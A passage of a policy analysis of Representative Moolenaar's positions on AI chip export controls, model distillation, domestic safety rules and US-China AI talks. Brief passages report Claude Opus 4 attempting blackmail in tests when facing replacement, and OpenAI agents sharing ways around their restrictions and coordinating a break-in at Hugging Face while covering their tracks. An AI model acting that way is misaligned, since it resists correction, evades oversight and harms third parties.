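Moolenaar has become stricter about renting chips to China. In August 2025 he wanted to let Chinese customers rent American chips up to the same technical limit as they could buy, because renting would also keep them dependent. Cloud companies would have had to turn away military users and anyone training a frontier model. By April 2026 his committee was recommending that Congress "prohibit" cloud access, although its detailed proposal was to require a licence. Alperovitch wanted tighter limits on sales than Moolenaar's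 benchmark would set. He told the hearing that Washington should grant no licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.

### How far behind China is

Moolenaar told the same hearing that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips, and that this was less than one week of American AI chip production after adjusting for quality. For that to be true, a year of American production would have to be more than 52 times Huawei's planned total.

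Chris McGuire, a former US official, reached a similar result. He calculated that if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would provide about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. At the same rate, 750,000 chips would provide 1.5%, or about five and a half days of Nvidia's production.

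The Institute for Progress, a think tank that the committee cited, compared factory capacity instead of finished chips. It estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic chips after adjusting for quality, so they could match a year of Chinese production in about ten days. After it also allowed for Huawei's much higher defect rate, the ratio rose to 170 to 180, or about two days. Moolenaar's "less than a week" is therefore plausible. But the production is American mainly in that American companies design the chips, many of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. McGuire made his estimate independently of Moolenaar, but he too opposes loosening controls.

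These numbers seem to conflict with *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in which the House Select Committee on China quoted an executive who put the American lead at "closer to three months". Eight months later, Moolenaar told Lutnick that China remained far behind. But the executive was apparently talking about how good the models were, and Moolenaar about total compute. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Moolenaar said the United States had roughly 75% of the world's supply.

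In November 2026, Moolenaar cited a hacking test in which Zhipu's newest model nearly matched an American model from five months earlier. The result suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models is still a matter of months. But the test covers only one skill, and the tester competes with Zhipu.

An enormous advantage in chip production has not given American developers a long lead in models. Distillation and rented chips explain part of this, and Moolenaar's policies would reduce both. Chinese developers have also learned to train models with less compute, which export controls can't prevent and may encourage. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if Alperovitch is right that AI will soon speed up its own improvement, because the first country to reach that point would have an advantage that keeps growing. If he is wrong, Moolenaar's case requires the compute gap to produce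 a much longer lead than it has so far.

### Copied models and the Model Theft Act

By 2026 the House Select Committee on China had much more detail on distillation, still mostly from American AI companies. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI told the committee that most of the adversarial distillation it saw appeared to come from China. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not find that such attacks came only from China.

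The committee also described a Chinese market for resold access to American models. One wholesaler, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller sellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that it had not confirmed whether American developers had linked abuse to each of the services it named.

These figures are good evidence of large-scale copying, but they do not measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from it. The committee also claimed that the Chinese state can access every prompt on the resale networks because China Telecom and China Unicom carry the traffic. This argument is as weak as the earlier one about China Mobile, because a carrier cannot normally read encrypted messages. But the resellers could read the prompts, and Chinese law could compel them to cooperate.

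Moolenaar is an original cosponsor of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). The next day the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. The bill has not become law. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it.

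The bill would create a public list of foreign companies that extract American models' abilities, and the government could base sanctions on it. Critics think the bill defines distillation too broadly, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026). The definition relies on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want it to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the list might otherwise be based only on AI companies' claims.

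Both changes would improve the bill. The committee's own proposed definition of adversarial distillation has the same fault. It requires only one of three conditions, one of which is breaking terms that forbid using a model's answers to improve a competing system. A developer who opened an account honestly, under its own name, could meet that condition.

The administration has been slower to act than Moolenaar's committee wanted. The committee had recommended that Commerce consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October Commerce had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. By then Anthropic had stopped users from editing past conversations, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning.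 Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that later that month members of both parties proposed a separate bill that would have federal standards officials write guidance on these attacks.

### The defence bill and Nvidia's testimony

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include three export-control measures in the annual defence bill. They expected to release the text within days, but none of the measures was yet law.

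The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The administration already prohibits Blackwell sales, as Moolenaar noted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026), so the ban would mainly prevent it from reversing that policy. Moolenaar argues that companies need this certainty and that policy should not change with each administration. The act would not ban sales of the H200, which he had opposed, but would give Congress 30 days to block each licence.

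The second measure is the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips end up. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking tools and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened it so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. The three measures do not include the SCALE Act, which would write a version of the floating benchmark into law.

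Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to House members in private on 1 December. VoteWiser's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. Moolenaar said Huang had "dropped his longstanding argument that chip smuggling is 'fake news'". Two days later Huang acknowledged at a public Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

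His admission does not prove that Nvidia knew about particular shipments. Huang said the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. Moolenaar's main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that he says obtained over $12 billion of advanced chips, nearly five times the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Investigators are still examining whether any of these chips went to China, and Huang testified that to the best of his knowledge they had not. Moolenaar also blames the Commerce Department, which he says had not updated the Entity List for a year. He thinks Megaspeed belonged on the list because it was working with Alibaba.

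Nvidia now accepts some tracking. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits. The requirement applies to cloud companies, so it would not by itself catch chips sold through front companies like those in several of the smuggling cases.

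## Safety rules at home and the critics of race framing

Moolenaar wants new duties for companies that sell chips and for countries that buy them. He has said much less about how American developers should test and control their own models. Others who share his view of China have used that view to argue both for and against rules on those developers.

### Moolenaar's own record

On 23 May 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the Commerce Department to expand the AI Safety Institute's role, less than two weeks before the department renamed it CAISI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025), they wanted it to test the most advanced Chinese models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses and compare them with American ones. It would also help companies prevent theft and prepare responses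 to developments in the competition, so that China could not take Washington by surprise.

All of this work concerned China, but the letter still showed confidence in a body that tests AI for dangers, at a time when its parent agency was under pressure. A month later Jill Tokuda, a Democrat on the committee, said the agency had faced a cut of up to 20% of its workforce.

Moolenaar gave his clearest warning about misuse in the framework letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 27 June 2025. He wrote that building a weapon of mass destruction used to take a rare combination of expertise and radical intent, but that capable AI may soon remove the need for experts and could give terrorists step-by-step instructions for a bioweapon. He called such risks "present now and growing", but raised them as a reason to worry about whom China might share its models with.

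Tests by Anthropic partly support Moolenaar. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) reported that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while Anthropic's two newest models refused 12 and 13. But R1 scored about 22 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Although R1 did better than the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one weapons test, it was generally less capable. An American model could therefore do more harm if someone got past its safeguards, which is a reason for rules on American models that Moolenaar did not give.

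His proposal to keep the weights of frontier models under American control would reduce that danger anyway, because terrorists could not download the models and strip out the safeguards. The proposal would also restrict American companies more than many safety rules would.

In November 2026, Moolenaar still saw Chinese models as the danger. In their foreword to the joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, he and Garbarino described break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn. The attacker had reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The chairmen also mentioned superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but they described it as something America was spending billions to build while Beijing copied American work.

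### The vote on state AI laws

Moolenaar came closest to taking a position on domestic AI rules when he voted for a House budget bill on 22 May 2025, the day before the letter about the AI Safety Institute. The bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The House passed it by 215 votes to 214.

The bill also dealt with taxes, Medicaid and border security, so a vote for it is weak evidence of anyone's opinion of the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, another Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have opposed the bill if she had. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In July Moolenaar voted for the final bill without it, so he was evidently willing to pass the budget either way.

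As of early December 2026, Moolenaar does not appear to have taken a public position on preemption, safety rules for American frontier models, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

Moolenaar's colleague Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, explicitly cited China when he rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development in September 2026. He thought China would overtake the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). That moratorium would have restricted developers, unlike the one in the budget bill, which would have stopped state governments from regulating AI. Moolenaar may agree with Johnson, but his policies on China don't commit him to that view.

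### What the witnesses concluded

The three witnesses at Moolenaar's June 2025 hearing all wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about what this meant for safety.

Mahnken, the defence strategist, worried most about delay. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken replied "Absolutely." He feared that Americans would hold themselves back by worrying about everything that might go wrong, and suspected, without giving evidence, that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. But he did not oppose all regulation. When another member asked what mistakes Congress might make, the first he named was letting the free market rule, because China would take advantage of it.

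Clark argued that the country had to win the race but also had to "get safety right". He worried about misuse and about accidents, in which an AI does something its developers did not intend. Anthropic had given its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which suggested that the model would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark later told the committee that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. On this view, a country that neglects safety could lose the race as a result.

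Clark also told Dusty Johnson that he had seen no trade-off between safety and speed so far, and noted that airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars. The comparison fits faults that customers notice better than rare disasters that mostly harm other people. American carmakers also did not put seat belts in every car until the federal government required them in 1968. Clark was less confident when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about mandatory outside checks on high-risk AI. He said the question showed how hard it was to balance safety and speed, and that it was too early to decide. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it might have to undergo such checks.

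Clark's written testimony claimed of the danger of accidents that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Events in 2026 cast doubt on the first half of that claim. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German website, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and covered their tracks. Neither incident involved a Chinese model or laboratory, so a larger lead over China would not have prevented them.

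Beall distinguished two races. The first is a familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage, which he wanted America to win through faster deployment and less regulation. The second is a race towards superintelligence, in which people risk losing control of what they build. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, he said this second race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted a classified government programme to measure the risk of losing control. He was also open to narrow talks with Beijing, and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify that the other was complying.

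The witnesses also differed on state AI laws. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether the country needed a moratorium on them. Mahnken wanted to know the details first. Beall thought thousands of state bills would slow the country down, but that the public wanted protection. He therefore favoured preemption combined with federal safety rules. He warned that a lack of rules might lead to an accident and then excessive regulation, as he believed had happened with nuclear power. Clark shared that fear and preferred a federal framework, but wanted states to remain free to act if Congress did not.

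Moolenaar asked four questions, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript. Three were about controlling the spread of technology and one was about how to attract skilled immigrants safely. He did not ask about safety rules, state laws or loss of control. A chairman has only a few minutes, and other members raised those subjects, so his questions show what he considered most urgent but not necessarily what he thinks about the others.

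### Whether both countries are in the same race

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that China and the United States are pursuing different goals. Leading American companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, while Beijing puts more weight on using AI in factories, robots and public services. China's State Council issued a plan in August 2025 that fits this description, with a target of 70% adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027. If Chan is right, the United States could build the best model and still fall behind in getting value from AI.

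The best reply is that Chinese companies have ambitions of their own. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. Moolenaar's argument also does not require China to want superintelligence, because a Chinese model that can break into American networks is a threat whatever its developer's goal.

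Some evidence from Moolenaar's own committee supports Chan. The joint report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make foreign users dependent on Chinese technology. China could pursue market share this way even with models slightly worse than America's. Export controls would still matter, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. But America would not defeat this strategy just by keeping the most capable model, which is presumably why the chairmen also want a competitive American alternative.

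Other critics object that nobody has defined "winning". At the June hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Mahnken described a long-term competition without a finish line. Moolenaar said the question was whether "freedom or digital tyranny" would shape the future, which gives a reason to compete but no way to tell when the competition is over.

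He could answer that a country can benefit from being ahead even if the race never ends. His proposal to hold China to 10% of American compute is at least measurable. But whether the race ends matters a great deal for safety. People may reasonably accept fewer precautions for two years to win a race that will then end, but if the race is permanent, postponing safety rules until America has won means never adopting them.

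### Whether race talk makes AI less safe

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. Developers and governments who believe a rival is close behind have a reason to skimp on safety, and a rival who hears that talk may speed up. Among American politicians, Mike Johnson has used the race to argue against a pause.

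But invoking the race does not always weaken safety rules. Clark and Beall both used it to argue for more government testing, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws almost unanimously even though its supporters had invoked China. Moolenaar himself cited competition with China in calling for the AI Safety Institute to do more. Politicians can use the race to justify whichever policy they already prefer.

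Defenders of export controls go further and claim that a larger American lead would make AI safer, because developers who are far ahead can take precautions without losing their lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model that helps to test this claim. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

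A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The second-place team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will overtake if s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s > d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without losing its place.

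If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces this to 60%. So the defenders of export controls are right, at least within the model. But halving enmity to 0.5 while leaving the lead at 0.2 has the same effect. Moolenaar's policies are meant to increase the lead, but his description of the alternative to an American victory as digital tyranny probably increases enmity.

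Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is a problem for the May 2025 letter, which asked for regular comparisons of Chinese and American models. But officials who can't measure how close China is will guess, and wrongly believing that it is about to overtake the United States could be worse than knowing the actual gap.

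The biggest problem with applying the model to export controls is that only a developer's lead over its nearest rival counts. OpenAI's nearest rival is Anthropic or Google, and slowing Chinese companies does not slow either one. American developers could be ten years ahead of China and still cut corners to beat one another. To turn a national lead into time for safety work, they would need an agreement among themselves or a federal rule covering them all.

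Beall's testimony suggests how safety rules and export controls could be combined. He told LaHood that the two countries' relative speed is what matters. If safety rules delayed American developers by three months and export controls delayed Chinese developers by six, the American lead would grow by three months. The current lead is a matter of months, so the United States could probably keep it through several weeks of testing before each release, but not through a year's pause unless China paused too. Of the two policies, Moolenaar has proposed only export controls.

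### The talks with Beijing

Critics also fear that race framing will make cooperation with China impossible. Events in 2026 have not supported this fear so far, although the cooperation has been modest. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety, two years after the Biden administration held a first round in Geneva. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Moolenaar had wanted the AI Safety Institute to provide much the same knowledge.

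In September, House Democrats added to the pressure for AI diplomacy with China, as described in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first dialogue of the new round that month, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. American officials also announced plans for a line for the two sides to contact each other about AI incidents. But Trump and Xi then finished their Washington summit without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

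James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, gave a practical reason to continue AI talks with China. He said in early November that the CCP did not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems and water authorities any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). This is a stronger basis for talks than goodwill, because each side would benefit from preventing such accidents even if it completely distrusted the other.

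Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's remarks are evidence against Mahnken's suspicion that nobody in China discusses the risks, though they don't show how carefully Chinese developers work. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on minimum guardrails.

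Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also addresses one of Mahnken's fears, that Chinese commanders might trust an algorithm's prediction of victory and start a war. But it places no limits on training or releasing models, and "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving it in a few seconds.

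Washington had tightened its chip rules just before the summit, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over export controls remained unresolved. The leaders still talked about AI safety, so Moolenaar's controls and Beall's narrow dialogue can evidently coexist, though the controls may make China less willing to offer much.

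Moolenaar's comments on diplomacy with China suggest caution, but they were about nuclear risks and trade. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), he said it was important for Trump to meet foreign leaders and discuss reducing nuclear risks, but he expected no agreements and said China had resisted joining any. Kharon reported that, after an earlier one-year trade truce, he told a conference that the Chinese often "don't live up to their commitments".

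If he applied that doubt to AI, he would have to ask how either country could check on the other. Beall also made such checks a condition for a deal. The location verification Moolenaar wants for exported chips might help, because inspectors would need to know where large groups of chips were. It would not cover the chips Huawei makes in China.
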